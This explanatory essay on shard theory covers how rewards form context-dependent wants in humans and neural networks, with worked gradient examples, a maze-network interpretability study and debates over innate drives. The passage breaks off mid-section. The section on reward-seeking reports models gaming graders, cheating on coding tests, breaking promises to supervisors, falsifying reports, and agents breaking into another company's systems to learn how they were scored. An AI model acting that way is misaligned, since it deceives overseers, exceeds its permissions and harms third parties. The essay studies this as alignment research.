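# Learned primitive goals ("shards") as a route to human-like motivation in AI systems

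## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, think that training could give an artificial neural network human-like wants rather than rules about how to behave, though this is still an open question. On their account, a child is born with a set of crude rewards, such as the one that sugar sets off when the child is hungry. Learning turns these rewards into simple wants, or primitive goals, and more complex motives grow out of those. If people acquire their motives this way, a training process that resembles a human lifetime in the right respects might give a machine similar ones. The best-known version of this idea is shard theory, named after the "shard", a learned influence on decisions that is active only in some contexts.

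Wants and rules affect a person's planning differently. Quintin Pope, one of the originators of shard theory, gave an example in a 2023 interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research. People thinking about how to get someone's mother out of a burning building first imagine a fire crew carrying her to safety. They do not think of an explosion that throws her corpse clear, although that would also get her out. They need no rule against the explosion because their values have already affected which plans come to mind. Later, when a person compares several plans, values also affect which one they prefer.

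### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large calculation that turns numbers representing a text, an image or a sensor reading into numbers representing a word, a label or a movement. The numbers pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The architecture is how the units connect. The weights hold what the network has learned. Before training they are mostly random, so the output is useless.

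Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For each weight, the computer works out how much the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. A gradient step moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If a weight is 0.50, its slope is 2 and the step size is 0.01, the new weight is 0.50 − (0.01 × 2) = 0.48. Training repeats this step many times on different pieces of data. A formula like this, which sets how experience changes the weights, is called a learning rule.

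Self-supervised prediction needs no human labels because the right answers are already in the data. A language model reads part of a text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that does come next, so a probability of 0.10 gives a loss of 2.30 and a probability of 0.50 gives a loss of 0.69. To lower the loss over a large body of text, the network has to learn grammar, facts and styles of reasoning.

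Reinforcement learning works without a right answer to copy. The system acts, and a reward function turns the resulting situation into a number. One of the simplest learning rules of this type is

change in weights = step size × reward × gradient of log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in situation s. The last term is the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more likely. A positive reward moves them that way, and a negative one moves them back. When a game-playing program receives a single reward after two hundred moves, something must determine which of the earlier computations to strengthen. That part of learning is credit assignment.

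Chatbot developers commonly combine the two methods, training first on prediction and then with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning. Pope told Filan that the brain does much the same. He said that most of a person's cognition comes from predicting sensory signals over several timescales, with a little reinforcement learning to direct it. One difference, he noted, is that reward acts on the brain throughout life, including childhood.

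### Evolution and the single lifetime

People took shape at two levels. Over many generations, natural selection shaped the learning machinery of the brain and its innate drives, the built-in circuits that issue reward or punishment. Within each life, that machinery and those drives met a particular environment, and the person's values formed. Researchers in machine learning call the fast process the inner loop and the slow one the outer loop. In symbols, let φ stand for everything that learning starts with: the architecture, the learning rule, the reward function and the initial weights. Then

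inner loop: final weights = Learn(φ, experience)

outer loop: change φ so that the final weights score better on some measure F

For animals, F is reproductive success. In AI development, the outer loop consists mostly of engineers trying a reward function or an architecture, looking at the trained system and revising their choice.

An essay in the magazine Asterisk explains that natural selection gave animals intermediate rewards, such as those for food and warmth, because a reward for reproduction would arrive far too late to teach a young animal anything. Animals also have rewards for play and exploration, which are of little use at the time but build skills for later. These rewards differ by species. The essay suggests that beavers may have a reward for picking up sticks, while young squirrels attend to acorns, even though the learning parts of mammalian brains have largely the same structure.

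The same drive can lead people to want different things, depending on their experiences. A collaborator of Pope's made this point in an early online discussion, *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe...*, whose full title describes human values as a product of that process. If a crude circuit gives a reward when a hungry person tastes sugar, someone who has only ever triggered it with lollipops learns to like lollipops, while someone who has only had chocolate learns to like chocolate. The genome supplies the circuit without specifying either sweet.

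Evolution and lifetime learning also differ in what they preserve. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) describes a generation of animals that together perform many billions of steps of learning and then die, losing everything they learned. Differences in reproductive success then shift the balance of inherited traits slightly, and the next generation starts again. Pope concludes that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. A training run is closer to one long lifetime, and what is learned is kept at the end. For the proposal, this means the process to imitate is learning within a human lifetime, and evolution matters chiefly as the source of what that learning starts with.

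### Where the proposal comes from

The idea reached a wider audience through *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a sequence of twelve posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. Pope was a doctoral student working on language processing at Oregon State University, and Alex Turner was a postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Their co-authors were Charles Foster and Logan Smith. CHAI's short notice of the work, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, says it starts from reinforcement learning and predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly predicts its own input. A later introduction, *Shard Theory: An Overview*, describes shard theory as a research programme on how the schedule of rewards relates to the values a learner ends up with, in both people and AI models.

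In the early discussion, Pope's collaborator explained that the aim was a mechanical account of what values are and how they form, which developers could use to recreate the important part of the process inside an AI. The plan was not to re-run evolution and hope that human values came out. A sceptic asked how fragile the human process is, which parts of it developers could safely leave out, and how they would know. The collaborator thought that the process was not very fragile, and granted that the theory did not settle how anyone would know it was right.

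Pope gave Filan two reasons for studying how people form values. The modest one is that anyone who wants to align an AI with human values should know what those values are. The stronger one is that repeating the process that forms human values may also reproduce aspects of them that nobody has noticed yet. He compared this to reproducing a painting. A photograph matches the visible surface more exactly than a painted copy does, but the copy also partly matches the texture of the brushwork and the smell of the paint, which the photographer never thought to record. Someone who does not know which features matter should therefore repeat the process that made the original. Filan objected that a camera gives much finer control over whatever one can measure. Pope agreed that the analogy fails there. In his view, nobody has a working counterpart to the camera, since only deep learning (the training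 of many-layered networks) has so far produced capable systems.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, came to similar ideas from neuroscience. In his fifteen-part series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he also issued as a preprint, he considers how people could safely use artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human ability, if someone built it on the brain's principles of learning and thought. Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns and a smaller, mostly hardwired part that supplies rewards and reflexes. He argues in his announcement of the completed series that understanding the brain well enough to build such a machine is dramatically easier than understanding it in full.

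Pope counts Byrnes as a close ally, but he told Filan that Byrnes wants to imitate the brain's mechanisms, while he himself studies the brain to find universal principles of reinforcement learning and would build a system on those. He added that the slogan of copying the process behind human values fits Byrnes better than it fits him.

The two also disagree about existing AI. Pope said in 2023 that the usual mixture of self-supervised prediction and reinforcement learning already resembles the brain in most ways that matter, and he did not want to copy some of the brain's other features. A person can change their morality by thinking privately about moral philosophy, with no outward sign, whereas a language model such as GPT-4 changed its weights only when its developers ran a training step on text they could inspect. His own projects therefore did not resemble an artificial childhood; one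 was a method for automatically detecting how further training had changed a model's behaviour. Byrnes, according to Asterisk, doubts that large language models will lead to general intelligence. He expects developers to arrive at a more brain-like design that builds a model of the world and never stops learning. The essay acknowledges that if language models do suffice, his account of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

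Because Byrnes expects a different kind of machine, he puts more weight on the choice of rewards. In the conclusion of his series, he separates how the brain's reinforcement learning works from what its reward function is. He wants researchers to work out the innate circuits behind human social and moral behaviour. An automatically generated summary posted with the announcement of a revised edition lists "reward function design" as a second priority beside that work. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward* names two possible routes to a safe brain-like machine. In "controlled AGI", designers choose particular motives and aim for them. In "social-instinct AGI", they build in drives modelled on human social ones and let the machine's motives develop from these through experience. Byrnes warns that raising such a machine in a loving human family would not be enough to make it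 safe.

### The argument in five premises

Pope and Byrnes differ on methods, but the hope of human-like motives in a machine rests on one argument with five premises.

1. Human motives are mostly learned from crude innate rewards. "Learned" here does not mean independent of the genes. Pope rejects the blank slate, and his first guess for any behavioural trait is that genes and environment contribute about half each. His claim concerns the route: genes act mainly through the reward circuits and the settings of the learning process, and seldom by specifying a behaviour directly. He also allows for other influences, such as a tendency of infants to look at faces.

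2. That learning gives similar results across different brains and childhoods. In the terms of machine learning, there is a convergence of goals. Pope's examples are people who are blind and people who have lived since soon after birth with one hemisphere of the brain. Evolution can hardly have prepared the learning process for either condition, yet he sees no great difference between their values and anyone else's. The premise allows for variation in detail. Pope's collaborator imagined a person whose innate rewards for small fluffy animals and for scuttling spiders had changed places, and expected that person and the original to get along mostly fine.

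3. A network with suitable architecture, learning rule, rewards and experience would go the same way. This carries the claim from people to machines, and it requires only that some such combination exists. Pope supports it with likenesses between brains and trained networks. When a person and a language model process the same text, for instance, a simple linear formula can predict much of the recorded activity in the person's language areas from the activity inside the model. The prediction is much worse when the model is untrained.

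4. Suitable rewards can be found, by design or by search. Designers might write the reward function themselves, perhaps after neuroscientists have worked out the human one. Alternatively, a computer might run the outer loop. It could try random variations of the reward function and keep those that lead to better results, or it could calculate a meta-gradient, which shows how a small change in the reward function would alter the outcome of the whole inner loop. Asterisk describes training signals as the least explored of the three main ingredients of AI, the other two being architectures and learning rules.

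5. A system with such motives would be safer. The comparison is with systems that developers train or instruct in other ways, and the reason is the one behind the story of the painting: motives that formed as human motives do might cover cases that nobody foresaw. The premise needs those motives to extend to people. The sceptic in the early discussion expected that a process like the human one would produce machines that care about other machines of their kind. The essay in Asterisk, which favours Byrnes's programme, adds that even a perfect understanding of how the human brain steers itself might not carry over to an artificial superintelligence.

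## What a shard is and how reward forms one

A person's reward circuitry responds when a friend smiles. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke, so those thoughts come more readily in similar situations. According to CHAI's short notice, a friendship shard forms in this way. It affects the person's decisions when friends are around or there is a chance to see them, but has little effect when the person is filling in a tax return.

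A shard is a computation in a brain or an artificial network that is active only in some contexts, changes what the system does or plans while active, and was strengthened by past reinforcement in similar contexts. A subshard is a small working part of a shard. *Shard Theory: An Overview* gives the example of a circuit that triggers reaching for a visible red disc. Most shards are chains of many subshards. Two shards in one network may share a part, such as a face detector, or have separate ones. A network cannot have a shard for something it does not represent.

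A newborn sucks on whatever touches its lips, a reflex that the brainstem produces without any learning. An innate drive is also built in, but it works through learning. The sugar circuit makes whatever a hungry baby has just done more likely next time, but does not itself move the baby's hand. The circuit responds to simple sensory signals and has no concept of juice, whereas a juice shard can use that concept because it forms inside the network that learned it.

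Most shards are far simpler than subagents, which would be small agents inside the larger one, with their own world models and plans. The simplest shards only run a fixed sequence of movements when a certain thing comes into view, but according to the overview, large ones can become capable enough that it is useful to describe them as negotiating with each other. A utility function assigns a number to every possible state of the world, and an agent that follows it always prefers the state with the higher number. No brain could store such a ranking. The overview treats shards as a compressed version of that ranking, in which each shard supplies a term. Filan introduced his interview with Pope by asking whether a superhuman AI will ruthlessly pursue one coherent goal or have a mixture of desires that depend on the situation.

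### The baby and the juice pouch

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who enjoys juice. As retold in *Shard theory is it true for humans*, a later critique, the baby learns to grab the juice pouch, then to move around to find it, and then to model where it might be.

At first the learning parts of the baby's brain are close to random, so its arms flail, and reflexes drive the rest of its behavior. Eventually some juice reaches its tongue and the sugar circuit issues a reward. The overview suggests that credit assignment might follow a crude rule of strengthening whatever ran during the last thirty seconds and was not already running just before. This rule strengthens the movement that closed the baby's hand around the pouch, along with a kick that happened at the same time. But kicks do not reliably come before juice, so later rewards do not keep strengthening them, and at most they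 leave a tic. The baby keeps a simple habit of grabbing a pouch it can see.

Meanwhile, the baby's brain is learning to predict what it will see and hear. Rewards are too rare to teach it much about the world, but prediction gives it constant feedback, and from this it learns that a pouch still exists after it goes out of view. "Pouch behind me" can now be a context for action. Turning round brings the pouch into view and triggers the grab that brings juice, so credit assignment strengthens the turn as well. It may also strengthen crying, if crying brings a parent with a pouch. With each added behavior, the shard becomes active in more situations.

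Later the child can imagine a sequence of actions before acting, such as walking to the kitchen and asking for the fridge to be opened. If the imagined sequence ends in juice, the juice shard becomes active and makes the child more likely to carry it out. Pope and Turner call this bidding, a metaphor for how strongly a shard pushes for or against a plan. Another shard may push the other way, for example if the child has learned to enjoy a parent's approval and the parent has said no. A comment on *RL training processes create actors, not graders* explains that shards should come to depend on predicted outcomes because a shard steers towards its past rewards most effectively when it is sensitive to which choices lead to them.

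Some bids by an adult's shards concern the adult's own future motives. The overview gives the example of someone who dislikes their egotistical streak and turns down a place at a prestigious law school because life there would strengthen it. The overview explains moral reflection similarly, as a search for a rule that suits every capable shard in the situations it covers. What the rule implies in other situations is left to chance, which might explain why moral theories that handle familiar cases well often give strange answers in unfamiliar ones.

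### One rewarded grab in numbers

A common version of the simple reinforcement learning rule first subtracts a baseline, b, from the reward:

w ← w + α(r − b)∇log π(a | s)

Here w stands for the weights, α is the step size, r is the reward, and b is usually an estimate of the expected reward.

Suppose a baby's network can only grab or ignore. It gives each action a score by multiplying every feature in view by one of that action's weights and adding up the results. If d is the score for grabbing minus the score for ignoring, then

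π(grab) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

All weights start at zero, so d = 0 and the baby grabs with probability 0.5. The context "juice visible" has two features, a pouch and a blue wall, each with strength 0.71 so that their squares add up to 1. The baby grabs and gets a reward of 1, with α = 1 and b = 0. The update adds half of each feature's strength to the matching weight for grabbing and subtracts the same amount from the weight for ignoring. In this context, the score for grabbing rises to 0.5 and the score for ignoring falls to −0.5, so d = 1 and the probability of grabbing rises to 0.73.

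The new weights also apply in other contexts. After this one update, d in another context equals that context's overlap with the original context. The overlap is calculated by multiplying each feature of one context by the corresponding feature of the other and adding the results.

| Context | Overlap | Probability of grabbing |
|---|---|---|
| Pouch and blue wall | 1 | 0.73 |
| Pouch and green wall | 0.5 | 0.62 |
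| Toy chest and blue wall | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Garden, with neither a pouch nor a blue wall | 0 | 0.50 |

The baby is now more likely to grab in a blue room with no pouch, because the single reward reinforced grabbing in response to both the pouch and the wall. If it grabs at nothing beside the toy chest while b is still 0, the update is zero and the error remains. If b has risen to 0.5, then r − b is −0.5 and the probability of grabbing there falls to 0.53. Contexts like "juice visible" become precise through many such corrections. The updates also shrink as a habit forms. A second rewarded grab beside the pouch and the blue wall, with b = 0, would raise the probability only from 0.73 to 0.82.

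In actor-critic methods, a common extension, the system also learns to estimate how promising each situation is. These methods strengthen an action if it leads to a situation with a higher estimate than the one before, as noted in the comment on *RL training processes create actors, not graders*. The baby's turn towards the pouch can therefore gain strength before any juice arrives. The example shows how a single rule can produce an influence that is strong in one context, weaker in similar ones and absent elsewhere, although a brain or a large network has far more features, which change as it learns.

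### Why reward need not become the goal

The reward r only sets the size and direction of the update. The network does not need to represent r, predict it or prefer it. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, concludes from this that a network trained with deep reinforcement learning will not generally come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. He also concludes that a reward function is a schedule for strengthening computations, so designers should not read it as a statement of how good each outcome is.

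Under Turner's test for the first claim, a "reward optimizer" reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, it would choose the reward from eating pizza over the pizza itself. He expects most trained systems to fail this test because credit assignment can only strengthen thoughts that occur. Someone eating pizza with friends has mostly been thinking about the friends, the shop and the slice. If they had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, credit assignment would strengthen that thought, and with repetition they could come to care mainly about reward.

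Turner argues that training selects equally for everything that goes along with reward, in answer to the objection that it selects for high reward. If a system gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Some reinforcement learning methods have been proven to end up with the behaviour that collects the most reward, but these proofs rely on the learner exploring thoroughly. To explore that thoroughly, a person would have to try every drug to learn how rewarding it is, and people can decide not to.

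That choice is the basis of Turner's argument about wireheading, which means stimulating one's own reward circuit directly. Suppose someone with a strong juice shard could do this by pressing a button. The juice shard favors plans that lead to juice, and pressing the button leads to none. The person can also predict that each press would strengthen button-pressing at the expense of their other wants, so the juice shard and most of the others bid against the plan. This protection requires the person to understand the button's effect before pressing it, because a baby that hits it by accident will tend to hit it again. Turner compares this to keeping cocaine out of a crib. Pope adds that an AI might still want control of the button to stop other people from changing its values.

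Turner thinks most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. He does not know how pleasure relates to the brain's reward signal, but he concedes that if the two are closely related, many people would choose as reward optimizers do in at least this case. He expects both people and machines to have some weaker desires for reward alongside their main desires.

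In 2023 he added a note restricting the essay to policy-gradient methods without a built-in planner, like the update above. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an argument by the writer known as gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. A system that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward pursues reward because its designers built it to. So the essay's argument depends partly on whether a brain judges its plans by predicted reward or by learned wants, such as the desire for juice.

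### Whether trained models pursue the grader

Turner's argument is weakest for language models. A baby knows nothing about reward circuits when it starts to learn, so it has no thoughts about reward for reinforcement to strengthen. A language model, however, has already been trained on a lot of text about reward and grading when its reinforcement learning begins. Turner said in the original essay that he had not analysed this case, and he has since accepted that this earlier training makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought.

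*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests how far language models act on their beliefs about the grader, the automated process that scores their output. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and papers. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. No document showed a model acting on them. If both copies then write code in the style that their own documents say the grader rewards, beliefs about the grader are driving the choice. The researchers set the grader's preference against the users' because a model that learned only what the grader likes might assume that users like it too.

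They applied this to four snapshots from a capability-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On average across fourteen coding tests, the grader's influence relative to users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law grew between the early and late snapshots. The balance within pairs that excluded the grader changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

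In an experiment on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then face a coding task that gave it a reason to break the promise. When the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and a leadership that wants honesty, the late snapshot broke its promise 87% of the time. With the preferences reversed, it did so 9% of the time. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. A test that tempted the model to falsify a report gave a similar pattern. Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. In one, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, against 33 in the original model. In the other, it was 15 points, against 2.

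These results count against any confident prediction that trained models will ignore the process that rewards them. They do not quite meet Turner's test, since a model that breaks a promise in order to finish a task still finishes the task. The researchers' measure also does not distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. The evidence on growth comes from a single training run. When the team checked the method on a model they had trained to please users, three of four tests wrongly showed a slight lean towards the grader, which the team attributes to weak training.

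The findings fit the account of how shards form fairly well. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a certain kind of input, and they expect it to be strongest where training pressure was strong, as in coding. Reward-seeking of this kind is a shard aimed at the grader's approval, because it is a learned influence that is active in some settings and grew through reinforcement in similar ones. The findings do contradict the reassuring conclusion that some readers drew from the account.

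Cheating by itself is weaker evidence that a model values its score. A model that passes a test in an unintended way, by writing the expected answers into its program, may not care about the score. METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported in August 2026 on OpenAI agents that had broken into another company's systems during a test, apparently in large part to learn how the test scored them. Even a model's written reasoning about reward can be ambiguous, since "to get a high reward" may just mean "to do this well".

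### The maze-solving network

All of this evidence concerns behaviour and beliefs, whereas Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for goals inside a network. Other researchers had trained the network to find a piece of cheese in a maze. It has 3.5 million weights and fifteen image-processing layers, and it takes a small picture of the maze as input. Reaching the cheese ended the episode and earned a reward of 10. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In tests, the cheese could be anywhere, and the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right, a case of goal misgeneralisation.

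The researchers first tried to predict which way the network would go. They used about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner at some square. A simple statistical model with three distances as inputs predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. Even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps along the path, the network was more likely to go for the cheese when it was closer in a straight line.

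Mini and colleagues then examined a layer about halfway through the network. Its activity forms 128 channels, each a sixteen-by-sixteen grid of numbers. In eleven of the channels, the high numbers were where the cheese was. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the activity in those channels with activity from a different maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most likely move at the deciding square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The information in these channels is therefore mostly the position of the cheese.

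In a simpler experiment, the researchers set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, to 5.5. The network then often walked to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This did not work for every target, and the network was harder to steer to squares far from the path to the top right. Changing all eleven channels worked slightly better than changing one. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other circuits that track the cheese.

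The researchers also recorded the layer's activity with and without cheese in a maze and took the difference. Subtracting this difference while the network ran made it much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar difference for the top-right corner made the network more likely to head there, but subtracting it did not make that less likely. Subtracting the cheese difference and adding the corner difference at the same time preserved both effects.

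The cheese circuits meet two parts of the definition of a shard. Their influence on the network's movement towards the cheese depends on context, and changing the channels changes the network's behaviour. The evidence linking them to reinforcement is less direct, because Mini and colleagues studied a trained network and did not observe the circuits forming. They found mostly consistent behaviour in over a dozen networks trained with different cheese regions, which supports the idea that reward history matters, but they did not find the circuits that draw the network to the corner. The network also has only five possible moves and a single task. The study provides no evidence about planning or bargaining between shards.

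Later work on language models has added some evidence about change during training. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Fable 5 that the model's internal activity differed between training tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. This difference grew over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When the researchers pushed the model's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. This is closer to watching a shard form than anything in the maze study, though it is a developer's account of its own model.

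### Hard cases

A person who leaves sweets off the shopping list at home may still buy some when walking down the sweets aisle. In shard terms, the sight and smell of sweets activate a want that was inactive when the person wrote the list. An older explanation is that people overvalue whatever they can have immediately. These explanations can lead to different predictions. If shards are responsible, a familiar wrapper should tempt the shopper more than an unfamiliar one at the same distance, because only the familiar wrapper has been followed by reward. The shopper may also plan a route that avoids the aisle. The overview gives a similar example of a drinker who carefully stays away from bars but gives in once inside one.

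A vegan reading a menu is harder to explain. Suppose she used to love steak but gave up meat last week after reading about slaughterhouses. She has had no reward for turning steak down, yet seeing it on the menu no longer tempts her. A defender of shard theory can say that an older shard, formed by years of affection for animals, now responds to steak because she has learned to connect it with cows. That may well be right, but "context" then includes anything she can infer, and we can't predict much from the definition unless we can say beforehand which inferences will activate which shard.

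The definition does exclude some effects. For example, anyone who accepts shard theory should doubt a hypothetical report that people all over the world become more timid near sunflowers, even before looking at the data, because few people have a history of reward or punishment that connects sunflowers with timidity. One person could still have such a shard, perhaps after a bad encounter with bees in a sunflower field. But supporters could easily make up a history like this afterwards, so these cases test the theory only if they specify the history first.

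The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. Navarro and Fantino found in 2005 that pigeons do something similar, so the effect may not depend on a distinctly human motive such as a wish not to seem wasteful. The pigeons pecked for food in trials that sometimes became much longer partway through, when giving up and starting a new trial would have been the better choice. They often persisted, but less so when a visible signal marked the change. A shard theorist can easily explain this, because persisting had led to food before, and without a signal the bird was still in the context where it had done so. However, Navarro and Fantino, psychologists who study reinforcement, reached this kind of explanation without any notion of a shard.

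### Objections and replies

The pigeons illustrate a common complaint that shard theory offers little that is new. Critics say that its true parts already appeared in research on multi-agent models of the mind and on active inference, a theory in which the brain acts to bring its sensations into line with its predictions. They add that new names make the older work harder to find. Bidding also has a precedent in neuroscientists' descriptions of the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Regions of its brain compete to control its muscles, and a central structure lets the strongest one take control. One reader of Pope and Turner saw this as independent support for their account. The agreement does support their account of animals, but it also makes that account less original. Their contribution is mainly to apply these ideas to artificial networks, where researchers can change the rewards and examine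 the network's internal workings.

Shard theory also has no mathematical definition of a shard, so two researchers could apply the term differently to the same network. The worked example shows how an influence spreads between contexts, but it doesn't provide a way to tell where one shard ends and another begins in a network with billions of weights. Turner agrees that the theory needs more precision, and says this was why he proposed the maze study. Researchers could record how each reward changes a network's weights, then look for a small set of recurring changes. Each recurring change would be a shard, and the experiences that produced it would be its context. No one has tried this yet, but it has some chance of working because reinforcement learning seems to change relatively few of a language model's weights.

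Other objections point to cases where thinking changes what a person wants without any reward in between. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a donut, reads "600 calories" on the label and wants it less. He holds that reward signals are evidence about what is valuable, and that people can also revise their wants by reasoning from other evidence. A shard theorist could answer that the label activates a competing shard for health and leaves the want for the donut unchanged. The two explanations differ over what happens when the health concern no longer applies, for instance if the person learns that the donut is their last meal. If a competing shard was holding the want back, the want should return at full strength.

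The overview notes a related gap in explaining how people get better over their lives at working out which past decisions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without new punishment. A crude, built-in credit assignment process should not improve in this way. The overview suggests that shards may influence what the brain practises predicting, and so strengthen or weaken one another, but says this is underexplained.

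Planning is another weak point in the juice story, which moves from grabbing and searching to imagining futures as if rewards alone could explain every step. Children may instead learn to plan from other people, by copying them, following instructions and talking through what to do next. Shard theory can accommodate some of this, because a brain that learns to predict its parents' behaviour can then imitate them, and shards need only favour the plans that the brain comes up with. But then children get their method of planning from their surroundings, as well as their occasions for reward, and a training process that copied only the rewards would leave out part of what helps people get what they want. In the discussion below *Shard theory is it true for humans*, one commenter accepts the theory for very basic reinforcement learning systems and leaves open whether larger ones, running for longer,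 would develop higher-level goals.

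## Innate drives and what the genome can specify

The juice shard depends on an innate sugar circuit. If richer motives grow out of circuits like this one, anyone hoping to reproduce human motives needs to know what else people are born with. Psychologists have drawn up many lists of basic motives, including one that Kenrick and colleagues published in 2010, based on how each motive relates to reproduction. The blogger dynomight briefly describes its seven entries in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*. Simple signals could trigger parts of all seven, but most also seem to need concepts that a child must first learn. The last two columns below are a rough sorting, not an experimental result.

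| Motive | Possible simple triggers | Parts that seem to need learned concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate physiological needs | Sweet taste, cold skin, shortage of air | Few |
| Self-protection | Pain, loud noise, a sudden drop | Fear of a diagnosis or a dangerous road |
| Affiliation (friends and family) | Touch, a smile, a familiar voice | Loyalty to an absent friend |
| Status and esteem | Perhaps an admiring or angry face | Reputation, rank, professional respect |
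| Finding a mate | Body shape, smell, touch | Courtship, hopes for a relationship |
| Keeping a mate | Few | Suspicion of an affair |
| Parenting | A baby's cry, a cute face | Worry about a child's schooling |

Status is one of the hardest drives to explain by simple signals. Sugar always activates the same kind of receptor on the tongue, but no receptor in the eye detects that an email will ruin someone's reputation. Yet people care a great deal about status. In scores that dynomight admits making up, modern people get 10 out of 10 for pursuing status as strongly as their ancestors did, and 9.5 for physiological needs. If that impression is roughly right, either the genome can somehow access learned concepts, or a lasting desire for status can grow from much simpler rewards.

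### Turner's argument

Turner argued for simpler rewards in July 2022. He compared the genome to a designer who wants an AI to value trees. Before training, nobody knows which numbers inside the network will come to represent trees, so nobody can write a program in advance that reads off how many trees the AI believes there are. The genome faces a brain that hasn't learned anything yet. His argument goes as follows:

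1. The cortex, the folded outer part of the brain that holds most learned concepts, learns them from scratch.
2. A concept such as "death" therefore has no address in the brain that the genome could predict.
3. A hard-wired circuit can only connect to things with predictable addresses, such as the nerve cells leaving the eye.
4. So the genome cannot specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes the person afraid.

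Turner applies the same reasoning to thoughts about family, cheating on a partner, gaining power and other people's higher status. He accepts that the genome could specify a detector for cute faces, because that circuit could connect to cells in the eye. He also accepts that genes indirectly shape the whole adult brain, much as training code and data shape a finished network.

If crude circuits produce most human values, AI developers might not need to locate a system's concepts before they can influence its motivations. If the genome does locate concepts, its method could be useful to developers, unless it relies on something they cannot copy. Turner first put the chance that the genome can access several interesting kinds of thought below 4%. He raised it to 8% after talking to another researcher, then lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s dispute among animal behaviour researchers.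 Konrad Lorenz had described pecking in chicks as innate, but other researchers traced it to movements that develop inside the egg.

### Where the premises hold

The case for learning from scratch starts from the fact that people have roughly 25,000 genes and 100 trillion connections between brain cells, so the genome cannot list the connections one by one. But a short program can produce a long, orderly output, so these numbers alone do not show that the cortex starts out random. Byrnes makes the narrower claim that genes set the large-scale wiring of the cortex and the differences between its regions, while the fine connections within each region start out close to random. Similarly, the designers of an image-processing network fix the order of its layers before training makes its weights meaningful. Turner considers learning from scratch sufficient for his conclusion but not necessary,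 so evidence of some innate structure would weaken his case without refuting it.

The premise about addresses is stronger. Byrnes grants that most people may store the concept of death in the same part of the brain, perhaps to the nearest millimetre. But a cubic millimetre of cortex contains tens of thousands of cells, and he sees no reason why the same ones should represent death in everyone. Some cultures might have two concepts of death where others have one, and young children have none. Turner adds that brain regions take on different functions in people blind from birth. A circuit connected to the usual address of the concept of a person would miss that concept in them, yet they care about other people. This suggests that such a circuit is not essential for caring about others, although sighted people might still have one.

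Most of Turner's critics disputed the premise about what a hard-wired circuit can connect to. One suggested that the genome could specify a concept by examples. If it encoded a few rough pictures of trees, a circuit could later look for the cells that responded most to them. The genome might similarly specify death as whatever follows severe illness and resembles dreamless sleep. Turner replied that the concepts in this description of death are also learned, and that such schemes tend to sound plausible and then fail.

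Another critic pointed to imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick learns to follow its parent. An innate circuit responds to something like a large moving object nearby, and the chick then learns what that object looks like in detail. The simple cue only has to pick out the right target during a short period early in life. If a person walks past during that period, the chick may follow the person instead, as one would expect if the innate part is crude. Turner answered that the chick's cue comes directly from its senses. He could not think of a similar sensory cue for "someone is cheating me" that would explain why people care so reliably about punishing cheats.

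A third reply is that a brain learning to predict the state of its own body will connect its concepts to the older circuits that control hunger, fear and reproduction. Animals had these circuits long before mammals had a large cortex. The connection may explain why merely imagining an armed attacker can produce physical fear. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that the connection extends to abstract concepts.

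These replies do not refute Turner's argument against the genome fixing in advance a connection between a circuit and a particular concept. They leave open the possibility that the genome can build a circuit that finds its concept through learning, and imprinting seems to be a simple example.

### The dispute over heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objected on different grounds. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), he argued that shard theory is too close to a blank slate and conflicts with studies of twins. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within a particular population, that goes along with genetic differences:

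heritability = genetic variance / total variance

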